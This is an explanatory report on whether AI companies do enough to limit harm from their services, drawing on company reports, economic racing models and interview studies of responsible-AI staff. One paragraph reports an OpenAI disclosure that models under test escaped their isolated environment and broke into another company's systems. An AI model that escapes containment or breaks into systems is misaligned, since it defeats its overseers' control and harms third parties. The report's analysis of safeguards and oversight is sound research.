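# Do technology companies do enough to limit harm from their AI services? The evidence from employees and outside critics

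## What companies do to limit AI harms, and what would count as enough

Technology companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) services employ people to find and reduce the harm those services may do. For example, a hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, and an image generator may produce sexual images of children. A very capable model may help someone make a biological weapon, or act against the instructions of the people running it. Companies try to prevent or reduce these harms with safeguards such as refusal rules, content filters, age checks and monitoring.

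Some employees who work on limiting AI harms, and many outside critics, say that this work lacks staff and money, that companies put product plans ahead of it, or that it is too weak for the risks. The companies and some of their other employees disagree. The dispute is partly about what the companies have done and partly about how much would be enough.

### One service from design to release

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) contains case studies of several products as they moved toward public release. Because Microsoft wrote and chose the case studies, they are better evidence of how the company intends the process to work than of how it usually works.

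One of the products is Copilot Health, a part of the Copilot chatbot that lets users combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft began by assessing the product's risks. Because health information is sensitive, this included a "Sensitive Use" review, an extra check the company requires when foreseeable use or misuse could cause serious injury, affect someone's legal status or life chances, or restrict human rights. The product team and the company's Office of Responsible AI identified two dangers: answers that rely on poor sources, and answers that miss something the user left out. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which would make a doctor think of a blood clot.

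The team then ran automated tests that clinicians and safety experts had helped design. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries judged the answers, as did members of the public. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, looked for unusual failures. Copilot Health addresses the two dangers by favouring sources that meet a published credibility standard and by asking follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

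Safeguards often make a system less useful, as with Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1. Testers first ran the model without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures. They then turned on programs that screen both prompts and pictures, attacked the system again, and added detectors for what still got through. Late in the process, they noticed that an innocent prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though it didn't mention them. The company made the filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

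A product or model must pass an internal check, called a launch review, before release. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. The company also publishes short "cards" that describe what a system is for, what it can do and where it fails. It released Copilot Health in stages, starting in May 2026 with selected adult users in the United States.

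Companies continue to monitor their AI services after release. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025, and more than 600 of these became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

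Frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples), have to start limiting harm earlier, because their models can do damage before anyone outside has used them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring, recounts the episode at length. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly begins with containing models during research. It then covers alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and finally protections for public release.

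Frontier labs also publish safety frameworks, policies that link levels of model capability to the safeguards the company promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for each of several risks. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and the top tier if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Staff then estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk exceeds an "acceptable" level, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until further measures reduce it.

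A stricter tool is the safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries would be hard.

### Responsible-AI teams and safety teams

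Two kinds of staff do most of this work, and they come from different places.

Responsible AI is the work a company does to find and reduce harms such as bias, privacy loss and danger to users. Teams dedicated to this work, once often called AI ethics teams, grew out of a loss of public trust in the late 2010s. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) connects them with the "techlash" that followed scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Companies published ethical principles, hired social scientists and had engineers build tools that test for bias. Microsoft wrote the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019.

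At first, much of this work depended on individuals who happened to care. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry. In the earlier studies, developers came across biases by accident or raised them in casual conversation. From about 2023, the studies describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and routine documentation. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, a possible conflict of interest when they report progress, but they also report that responsible-AI teams remain badly understaffed.

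Safety teams, found mainly at the frontier labs, work on severe misuse and on keeping very capable models under human control. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to work out how a model could cause severe harm, test whether it has the capabilities to do so, and set the thresholds at which the company must act (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The four areas of concern in the company's framework are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Harms that affect people one at a time, such as a biased loan decision or a bad medical answer, fall mostly to responsible-AI staff.

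Work on AI safety and AI ethics overlaps. Microsoft implements its policies on frontier models and on emotionally sensitive chatbots through the same internal standard, and some scholars use "responsible AI" for both kinds of work. The two fields also share technical problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) links ethics researchers' concern for transparency to safety researchers' work on interpretability, since both groups want to know why a model produced a given output. Both also need people to be able to supervise systems too complex to check by hand.

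Ethics and safety researchers disagree about priorities. Ethics researchers tend to treat AI as a problem of justice, while safety researchers tend to treat it as a problem of control. Many on the ethics side argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that are happening now, often to people with little power. Safety researchers usually reply that waiting for evidence of a catastrophe means waiting too long. Some also complain that the remedies ethics researchers propose are hard to put into practice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cautions against attributing the divide to money and rivalry alone, though both contribute.

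AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other's concerns in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. A paper on a better fairness test has little reason to mention loss of control, so the 95.4% figure is better evidence that the fields work separately than that they dislike each other. Inside a company, though, the two groups may share a budget, and a company that satisfies one group can still look negligent to the other.

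### Who takes part in the dispute

Harm-reduction staff see the test results and the arguments before a launch, but their employer can fire them, and many have signed contracts that limit what they may say. Some of those contracts include non-disparagement clauses, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. Other engineers and product managers build the service and want to release it. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found them friendly but still struggled to get recommendations carried out. Executives control budgets and release dates. At Microsoft, a council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the responsible-AI programme and meets quarterly.

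Academics interview company staff and study products. Campaign groups press for stronger commitments and monitor whether companies keep their existing ones. Outside evaluators test the models, often under agreements with the developer. Microsoft used ten firms for general red-teaming over the past year, and eight firms and government institutes for specialist subjects such as biological and cyber weapons. Other groups grade the companies against one another.

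Only regulators can compel companies to act. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it breaks that framework.

### Five questions of sufficiency

"Enough" can mean at least five things, and people on both sides slide between them:

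1. Did the company keep its promises?
2. Did it give the work adequate resources?
3. Could staff delay a launch?
4. Could they object without penalty?
5. Did harm fall to an acceptable level?

Whether a company can break a promise about AI safety depends heavily on how the promise is worded. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme through which developers describe their practices, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Microsoft would break that promise if it found such a risk and continued. OpenAI's framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which no conduct could violate. Critics describe two related failings: decoupling, a gap between announced policy and daily practice, and ethics washing, the use of ethical commitments for reputation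 alone.

A company can give its responsible-AI team ample resources without giving it the power to delay a launch. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on Ali and colleagues' interviews, groups the two together when it faults companies for rarely "resourcing and empowering" their teams. Suppose a company has eighty specialists testing a chatbot for teenagers, with all the computing time they ask for. A week before launch, they find that its response to talk of suicide becomes unreliable in long conversations. They report this to the head of product, who launches on schedule anyway. The team had enough resources but couldn't delay the launch, and hiring another eighty specialists would not have changed the outcome. This is plausible, since several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe leaders pushing back when responsible-AI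 work would hold up a release.

OpenAI may be the reverse case. Its Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had resisted. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, it would be less able to learn when it should stop a release.

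Employees' freedom to object became a public issue when the two leaders of Google's ethics team left the company in disputed circumstances in 2020 and 2021. It also matters to the other questions, because employees who are afraid to speak up will not report a broken promise or an unsafe product.

The question about harm is the one most people care about and the hardest to settle. Microsoft and OpenAI both aim to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, and each company initially decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's framework describes dangerous capabilities in detail but sets no probability of disaster above which the company must hold a model back. A company could also do well on the first four questions and still cause serious harm, because nobody yet knows how to make the safeguards work, and a company that neglected them might avoid harm by luck.

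### Why outsiders find it hard to judge

Most of the relevant decisions are confidential. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and obtained 25 interviews. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who talked refused to be recorded. Company reports provide only some of the missing information. Microsoft reports the number of cases in its launch reviews but not how many products the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, so readers can't tell whether the reviews ever ended in anything but approval.

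Prevented harm leaves little evidence. If Copilot Health asks a user about a recent flight and the user gets to hospital in time to treat a blood clot, there may be no record that a worse version of the product would have missed it. A year without reported harm may mean that the safeguards worked, that few people tried to misuse the service, or that nobody noticed the damage. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers inside companies also struggled to prove the value of their results to managers who reward measurable gains.

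The public record is therefore a skewed sample. A failed launch can produce victims and lawsuits, while a flaw that a reviewer catches before launch usually stays in an internal file. Employees who resign in protest have more reason to speak than contented colleagues, and companies choose which successes to publicize. The public learned of the two delays at OpenAI when Kolter testified in a lawsuit, and it still does not know which models were delayed or what worried the committee.

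## Why a company might do too little: arguments from incentives and organisation

Outsiders see little of this work, so critics often argue from theory that a company under ordinary commercial pressure will do too little about harm, even if decent people run it. Their arguments concern who bears the harm, what competitors will do, and how large organisations handle unwelcome demands.

### Harm that other people pay for

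A hypothetical company is about to release a chatbot with a fault that would take a month to fix. Waiting would cost the company $50 million in sales. Launching now carries a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in harm, an expected harm of $100 million. If the company had to bear all the harm, it would wait. But most of the harm would fall on users and strangers. If the company would bear only 20% of it, waiting would save it $20 million, which is less than the lost sales, so it would launch.

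The company would choose to wait if it stood to lose more than half of the $2 billion harm. At exactly half, it would be indifferent, because 5% of $1 billion is the $50 million that waiting costs. Its current share is 20%, or $400 million. If a new liability law let victims recover another $400 million, its share would rise to 40% and it would still launch. If it also stood to lose $200 million in business because customers no longer trusted it, its share would reach 50%. A regulator could add a fine, or forbid the launch until the company fixed the fault.

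Executives might also launch because they think the risk is smaller than their testers estimate. If the chance of disaster is 2%, the expected harm is $40 million, and launching makes sense even for a company that would bear all the harm itself. An outsider who sees a company launch over its testers' objections therefore can't tell whether it ignored other people's losses or disagreed with the testers about the odds.

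Nobody has measured the share of harm that AI companies bear themselves, but their warnings to investors offer indirect evidence. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that could matter to them financially. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the warnings that the companies involved had filed before and after. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news supply. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

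Warning investors about a harm is different from preventing it, and a company could work hard to limit a harm that it never mentions to shareholders. Still, the pattern fits the argument that companies treat a harm as their own risk when someone can make them pay for it.

Defenders of the companies reply that customers punish failures. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to take responsible AI more seriously, and every one of them mentioned fear of bad press. But journalists cover what makes a good story, which may not be what does the most damage. Fear of bad press can also discourage companies from acting openly. One interviewee's company was doing responsible AI work but was afraid to talk about it or do anything visible, in case journalists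 judged it inadequate.

Competition can increase the pressure from customers to make AI safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work, and Tsoy found a similar result when the developer was liable for accidents. The analysis leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents cost the agencies money, which is reasonable for bad advice about a booking but not for harm to people who were never customers.

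Insurers might also discipline companies, since an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. However, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, an insurer will not press a company to prevent harm for which no court would hold the company liable. Courts have also awarded very different damages for similar harms, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). And liability can discourage learning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their clients sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers, and hide the findings of an investigation so that nobody can use them as proof of negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance.

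If the argument is right, companies should spend most on preventing harms that lead to lawsuits or lost sales, and their safeguards should improve after liability rises. A company that repeatedly delayed products to prevent harms it would never have to pay for would be evidence against the argument. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested might be examples, but too little is public about them to tell.

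### Racing

A competitor makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the month's delay would also let a rival take customers worth $60 million. Waiting would then cost the company $110 million, which is more than the whole expected harm, so it would launch even if it had to pay for all of that harm. The public has less reason to care about the extra $60 million, because the rival would gain it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical version of this argument. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

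A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by *ε*. These two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

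When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. No team wants a disaster, but each would rather run the risk than let another team win.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely in the two-team case, and so does doubling *μ*, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners. The model also has only one round and one prize, whereas real AI companies release new models every few months and a company that comes second can still earn billions. Buyers in the model have no preference for a safer product, and the teams can't watch each other and respond.

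The conclusion can reverse when companies can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The firms in the model care only about profit, so their restraint doesn't depend on moral concern or government intervention.

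This is the best reply to the racing argument, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that firms know how large the risk is. Real executives disagree about this, and those who think the risk is small will race. The second is that firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge increases the danger. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once the teams learn how capable they are. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know to decide how much safety to give up, but cannot respond to a rival's move.

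Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines racing with uncompensated harm in a model of three labs. Each lab wants the commercial prize for leading, but counts only a third of the risk of catastrophe that its own speed adds, because all three share that risk. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so these are not forecasts, and the comparison between the two causes is more informative. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. If the starting risk is 25% instead, competition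 explains 44%, and uncompensated harm matters more.

In late September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, even a fivefold increase in the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety research lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

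*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Pairs of people played a game in which each repeatedly chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. Unsafe moves paid more and advanced the player 1.5 steps instead of one, but they raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally avoid risk would play more safely. When the researchers looked at the data again, they found that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they were behind.

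That looks like a race, but the researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it. Stronger evidence would come from the labs themselves, such as whether a lab shortens its safety tests after a rival releases a better model. A lab that fell behind and still kept its rules would be a counterexample.

### Whether one careful company can help

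Some people in the industry accept much of the racing argument and conclude that a careful company should stay in front, because less careful rivals will lead if it drops back. By keeping up, it can also show that safeguards are affordable, and customers and regulators can then demand them from every company. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes an ethics specialist at a large software company who hoped to start an "ethics race to the top" in this way.

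A leading company can at least change what its rivals say. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Voicing support requires little of a company, however. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its two rivals slow only part of the way, and the total reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve.

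A careful company also adds to the competition. In Gan's main calculation, the risk is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. That calculation assumes all the labs behave alike, so a cautious third lab would presumably add less risk, but to lower the risk overall it would still have to reduce it by more than its presence adds. The case for a careful company staying ahead would be stronger if rivals adopted its expensive safeguards, and weaker if it relaxed its own rules whenever they caught up.

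Companies copy what they can see their rivals doing, and published principles are easy to imitate. But companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues observe, so a rival may never hear about them.

### Decoupling and ethics washing

The arguments so far treat a company as a single decision-maker. Organisational theorists look at whether an announcement at the top changes the work further down. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* applies their idea of decoupling to technology companies. The idea goes back to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in the 1970s that organisations under outside pressure adopt formal policies to look legitimate, while much of the daily work continues as before. For example, a school principal may announce a reform but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

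Decoupling can take two forms. In the first, staff don't follow the policy. For example, a company requires a bias test before every launch, but teams skip it when they are late. In the second, staff follow the policy but it does little good. Every team runs the test, but the test doesn't predict which users the product will treat unfairly. The later theorists Bromley and Powell argued that outside scrutiny has made the second form more common, because skipping a published policy now looks like a moral failure. They expect this form especially where results are hard to measure, as they are in AI ethics.

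Ethics washing is a harsher charge than decoupling because it implies that the company is misleading people. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* quotes one definition of it as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". Decoupling can happen even when everyone involved is sincere.

Metcalf and colleagues explain how sincere people can end up doing too little. They interviewed 17 people, mostly staff responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California, and identified three habits of thought that shaped the work. Companies trusted talented engineers to judge the ethics of their own products. They looked for technical fixes, which turned open questions about who might suffer into checklists that staff could finish. They also assumed that ethics must not hurt sales, and one executive worried that following rules that competitors ignored would put a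 company at a disadvantage. An engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results."

Metcalf and colleagues' seventeen interviews can show how decoupling happens, but not how common it is. The researchers also had no companies without these habits to compare against, so they couldn't show that such companies cause less harm.

Companies can reply that it makes sense to trust their engineers because they know the systems best. Engineers have the code, the training data and the records of failed tests, and they can often tell whether a feared harm is technically possible. Microsoft's testers caught the trampoline fault in its image generator before release. But engineers can know how a system works without knowing how it will affect people, which is why Microsoft asked clinicians to judge Copilot Health. Insiders may also not disclose what they know. Allmendinger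 and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Trust in insiders would be easier to justify if outside testers, given full access, seldom found serious faults that the company had missed.

An auditor with access to company records could check for decoupling by picking fifty launches at random and seeing whether the required tests took place before release and whether any result changed the product. If the tests took place but never led to a change, either the policy was ineffective or the products were unusually good, and data on harm after release could help show which. The charge of ethics washing would need further evidence, such as records showing that a company advertised a programme its managers knew had no staff or no influence.

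### One central team or many product teams

Companies sometimes close a central responsible-AI team and say they are moving its work into product teams. A good argument for this is that a specialist who sits with the engineers can object while a design is still easy to change, whereas a central team may first see the product shortly before launch. Metcalf and colleagues give this argument some support, warning that ethics becomes a performance if companies treat it as something to implement and don't design the organisation around it.

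Critics suspect that when a company makes safety everyone's responsibility, nobody ends up responsible for it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter article from 2024, describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. The company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, executives lose interest, and some of the staff protest in public. The company then disbands the team in a reorganisation and says that its work is now everyone's job.

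Employees' incentives give critics another reason for doubt. One of the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and clicks. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date loses money if the launch is delayed but bears almost none of the harm, so the 20% in the chatbot example may be close to zero for the person who decides. A central team that has a separate budget and reports directly to senior executives is less exposed to that pressure, though managers can still ignore it.

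Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, reports that roles focused on ethics fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance grew to 66%. Donig interprets this as companies retreating from the question of what they should build, and adds that many of the remaining ethics posts are temporary and advisory. But these are shares of a changing total, so they don't show how many ethics jobs disappeared. Technical roles would probably also grow somewhat if companies really were moving the work into product teams.

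A company can assess harm through both a central team and its product teams, as Microsoft did when its product team and its Office of Responsible AI assessed Copilot Health together. When a company closes a central team, it is useful to know whether each product team has a named person with time set aside for the work, whether that person can delay a launch, and whether someone other than the product manager decides their pay. If the product teams then find at least as many problems before release as the central team did, the reorganisation probably helped.

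## What responsible-AI staff say in interview studies

Responsible-AI staff know from experience whether anyone can delay a launch over a problem. Researchers have interviewed them since about 2019, usually anonymously. The interviewees say their work has become much more professional, but that meeting a release date still often takes priority over it.

### More professional, still a low priority

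Deng and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed study, up to August 2025, in which researchers had questioned or observed people working on AI in industry. Of the 161 they found, two date from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each. Another 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments.

The studies show progress in both attitudes and practice. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and by the second round they thought their field was taking AI ethics more seriously. Besides the dedicated jobs and regular fairness tests mentioned earlier, studies published since 2023 describe teams that look for bias while they are still deciding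 what to build. For some employees, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that responsible AI ranks below other AI development, and the complaint appears in studies from the earliest to those of 2025. Both findings can be true, since a company can hire its first ten fairness testers and 500 engineers to build models in the same year. In a 2024 survey by Bughin, which is included in the review, more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe broadly agreed that their companies had policies on responsible AI. But the companies struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because these didn't match the stages of building a system.

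Designers, policy specialists and people who work with users are especially scarce, and their jobs are often insecure. Engineers who could run fairness tests spend their time on the models instead. Product teams usually set the schedule and the budget, and participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they had time only for superficial bias checks. Many staff work beyond their formal roles to fill the gaps, and the studies often cite this extra work as a cause of burnout. Others switch to projects with more resources.

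Under this pressure, a review can become a formality. Even people assigned to responsible AI often lack the training to do it well. Balayn and colleagues, in a 2023 study that the literature review includes, found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to justify the model. Because fairness measures can disagree, a team that chooses among them after seeing the results can often find one that makes its model look fair. In a clear case of decoupling, companies in finance, hiring and healthcare tended to formally require fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

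Start-ups find all this harder because they rarely have a dedicated team, and a company that may run out of money in six months has little room for work that doesn't bring in customers. But one person Wang and colleagues interviewed, who worked at a start-up that was not raising money at the time, said the company was freer to pursue its principles because it had no investors to please.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

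Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to explain the low priority in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, for which they interviewed 26 practitioners. Most described companies that acted only under outside pressure and held nobody accountable for the results. Recommendations from a conference workshop where the researchers presented early findings included giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product.

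For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of them with experience in responsible AI, and looked more closely at how product launches take priority over that work. Product managers controlled most of the staff time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. When an ethics worker wanted a team to collect better data, the work would delay the launch, and the money for it often had to come from the same budget. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a colleague's launch.

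Companies also judged teams by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said his team had to prove that ignoring a harm would lose the platform more money than addressing it. He didn't think he had seen any such proof while he was there, and without it the company went on promoting engagement. Some product teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. An ethics worker whom the researchers call Dave heard this often but had not found it to be true in practice.

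Technology companies reorganise often, and one intern had three bosses in three months. This is particularly hard on people who depend on goodwill. An ethics worker may spend half a year winning over a product manager, and then a reorganisation replaces that manager with someone who has never heard of the project.

Objecting could also be risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, and he would have had no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google had made headlines.

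The researchers also interviewed a director at a large company who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and saw no need to, because each product team had its own standards and a small central team could not audit everything. He was right about the second point, but he also said that ethical problems rarely came up at his company, although academics had publicly criticised his part of it several times for racial bias. The researchers separately asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny, but if it is at all typical, many of the people who control launches don't know whom to ask.

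These interviews are more than three years old, and some of what they describe has changed. Only a few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had seen a formal process in which a product team assessed possible harms early and a committee then reviewed the sensitive cases. The 2024 and 2025 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and steering committees at more companies. But a 2024 study of algorithm review boards, along with later work, found that these boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority or money.

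### One concern on its way to a launch

A hypothetical company is building a tool to summarise job applications for recruiters and plans to launch it in three months. A responsible-AI specialist there suspects that the summaries leave out more relevant experience when an applicant's English is not fluent.

Ethics staff have to know that an AI tool exists before they can raise a concern about it. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies and found that many relied on personal contacts to learn what product teams were planning. Some product teams kept their release dates secret. A product team could also decline to work with the ethics staff, who often had no authority to insist on a review, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023).

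Next, the specialist has to test the tool. At one company, the product team did not give the ethics staff access to a version that matched what users would get, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect the product's output. The specialist also needs to know which applicants are not fluent in English, which the company may not record. When personal data was missing, some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had used rough substitutes, such as a user's region or postal code.

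Suppose she manages to run the test and finds that the summaries omit a relevant job for 12% of the less fluent applicants and 5% of the others. An engineer asks her how large a gap is acceptable. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that they often heard this question and often had no clear answer, because neither the law nor the research set a threshold. The product manager can accept her figures and still decide that the gap is small enough.

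If he agrees that the gap is too large, they have to choose a fix. Collecting better training data would take four months. Telling the model to list every job an applicant has held would take a week, but it would make the summaries longer and might not close the gap. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't delay a launch. One interviewee thought that product teams would choose a quick patch nine times out of ten without responsible-AI staff involved. Patches can also cause new problems. One company hurriedly blocked a list of words before a public product demonstration, and the block broke some of its other systems.

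Responsible-AI specialists may get a compromise. In one case, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees used "time-boxes", in which a team agrees to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks to work on a problem. Teams like this because they know when the delay will end. But a time-box commits them only to making an effort, so the product can still launch with the problem unfixed.

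If a responsible-AI specialist were still unhappy a week before launch, the product manager would make the final decision at many of the companies in these studies, unless someone more senior stepped in. An applied scientist recalled that when the ethics team joined a major project three months before launch, it was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." This happened at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

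Some companies gave reviewers more power. Product teams had to submit test results at several stages, and senior leaders questioned figures that looked cherry-picked. Teams had to make essential changes before release and could leave others until later. At such a company, a team would have to fix the missing jobs before release only if reviewers considered the fix essential. Otherwise, it would compete with new features for a place in the next version. Staff at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some faults that later dominated the news had been known internally before the generative AI products were released.

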